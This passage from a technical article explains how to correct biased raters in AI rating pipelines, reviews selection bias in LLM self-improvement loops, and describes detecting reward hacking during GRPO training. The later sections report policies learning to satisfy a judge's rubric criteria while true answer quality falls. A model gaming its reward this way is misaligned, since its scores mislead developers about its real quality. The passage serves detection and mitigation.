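If the developer knows each rater's σ, the formula for expected quality can combine the old and new scores. Suppose the erratic rater gave answer A a score of 3.2 and a careful rater then gives it 1.0. Its expected quality is 0.91, while the plain average of the two scores is 2.1.

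### Evidence from self-improvement loops

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence on re-scoring. In its main experiments, a Qwen model writes four new versions of its own instructions each round. The loop tests them on a small set of questions, reused for up to 20 rounds, and keeps the best version if it beats the current one. Like an erratic rater, this small test can overrate an instruction by luck. Hu and Tang also measured true accuracy on 600 separate questions.

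In the preregistered part of the study, the final score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points too high when there were 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high when there were 256. On a task of sorting messages from bank customers, the loop's score with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

A larger test sometimes improved the true gain as well as the estimate of it. On TREC, a question-classification task, the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 selection questions to 24.2 with 256. On grade-school maths, test size made no clear difference.

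Testing the first and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 questions used to compare candidates. But the true gain averaged only 6.2 points, so a single check of this size still can't reliably show whether a particular loop worked.

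Stricter rules for accepting a change did not beat simply keeping the best version. With 16 questions, a rule based on earlier pilot runs scored 2.1 points lower, and choosing on half of the questions and confirming on the other half scored 1.6 points lower. Both differences could be due to chance. Requiring statistical significance clearly hurt results on TREC, by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it rejected many real improvements.

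The choose-and-confirm rule failed even though it resembles re-scoring. It split 16 questions into two sets of eight, which made each test noisier, and reused both sets in every round, so the confirming questions were fresh only once. Re-scoring winners adds new ratings instead of dividing the old ones. Hu and Tang also used fresh questions with exact answers, not fresh raters, so the benefit in a rating pipeline remains unmeasured. Their results are stronger evidence for measuring progress with fresh scores than for any stricter acceptance rule.

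### Checking a pipeline

A developer whose logs identify the raters can start by calculating each rater's over-representation ratio among the selected outputs. The calculation should use the same cut-off or n as the real pipeline, because the ratio depends on how strict the selection is. The ratio is also worth calculating for each vendor, judge version and set of instructions.

When raters have few selected outputs each, some can have high ratios by chance. Suppose 50 equally good raters each score 2% of the outputs, and the developer selects 246. Each rater would average about five selected outputs but has a 3% chance of having ten or more, a ratio of at least 2. One or two of the 50 will probably reach that level. A threshold of 13 selected outputs, a ratio of 2.6, would flag at least one of them in about 8% of such checks.

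A high ratio doesn't show what is wrong, so the next step is to have careful raters rescore a sample of the outputs the flagged rater scored. The sample should include winners and outputs drawn at random from everything that person rated. The table shows the expected results for the worked example, where the flagged group scored 10% of the outputs and the cut-off was 2.5.

| Flagged raters | Ratio | First score minus new score, winners | First score minus new score, random outputs | Correlation of first and new scores, random outputs | What to do |
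|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (b = 1) | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.80 | Subtract b and select again |
| Erratic (σ = 2) | 5.4 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.40 | Select on expected quality, or collect more ratings |
| Stretch the scale (a = 2) | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.87 | Divide by a and select again |
| Careful, but received outputs one point better | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 | Keep the scores and check how outputs were assigned |

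Lenient raters and careful raters who scored better outputs have the same ratio, and only the new ratings can tell them apart. The random outputs show whether a rater is lenient, and the correlation distinguishes erratic raters from those who use a wider range of scores. About 17 random outputs are enough to tell a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.87, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

Some drop is normal, since even winners scored by ordinary careful raters score 0.6 points lower the second time. If the drop is large for everyone, removing individual raters won't help much, and the developer should collect more ratings per output or select less strictly. Before removing a single erratic rater, the developer should look for a cause, such as confusing instructions or very long shifts.

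After making a correction, the developer should select outputs again and recalculate the ratios. They don't all need to equal 1, because the expected-quality rule gives erratic raters a ratio near zero.

These checks can't detect errors that all the raters share, which a policy can learn to exploit during training. To find these errors, the developer needs a judge that plays no part in the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with GRPO on rewards from GPT-4o mini, which checked answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of prompts. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, so using it for every reward would have been expensive.

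On medical questions, the training judge's and the stronger judge's scores both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

A large gap between the judges' scores may only mean that one judge is more lenient. A constant difference in leniency can't make one score fall while the other rises, so Yang and colleagues look for the point where the scores diverge. They note that the stronger judge's errors could also change as the policy changes, so the developer should read some of the answers on which the judges disagree.

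If the scores diverge, the developer should stop training and consider going back to the checkpoint where the stronger judge's score was highest. That checkpoint was picked from many for its high score, so the developer needs to confirm the score on fresh prompts. The developer can then use the disagreements between the judges to find which criteria the policy has learned to satisfy without improving its answers.

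Yang and colleagues also tried dropping a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, scoring all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. With 50% dropped, the stronger judge's average score for the 8-billion-parameter model late in training was 30.1% on medical questions and 57.4% on science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% when all criteria were used. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with all criteria, so the developer would still need to watch for divergence.

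If both judges' scores keep rising, training can continue, but the judges may be making the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges often did. The developer should therefore also have careful people regularly score a small random sample of the policy's answers. If the human scores fall while both judges' scores rise, the developer should pause training to correct the reward.
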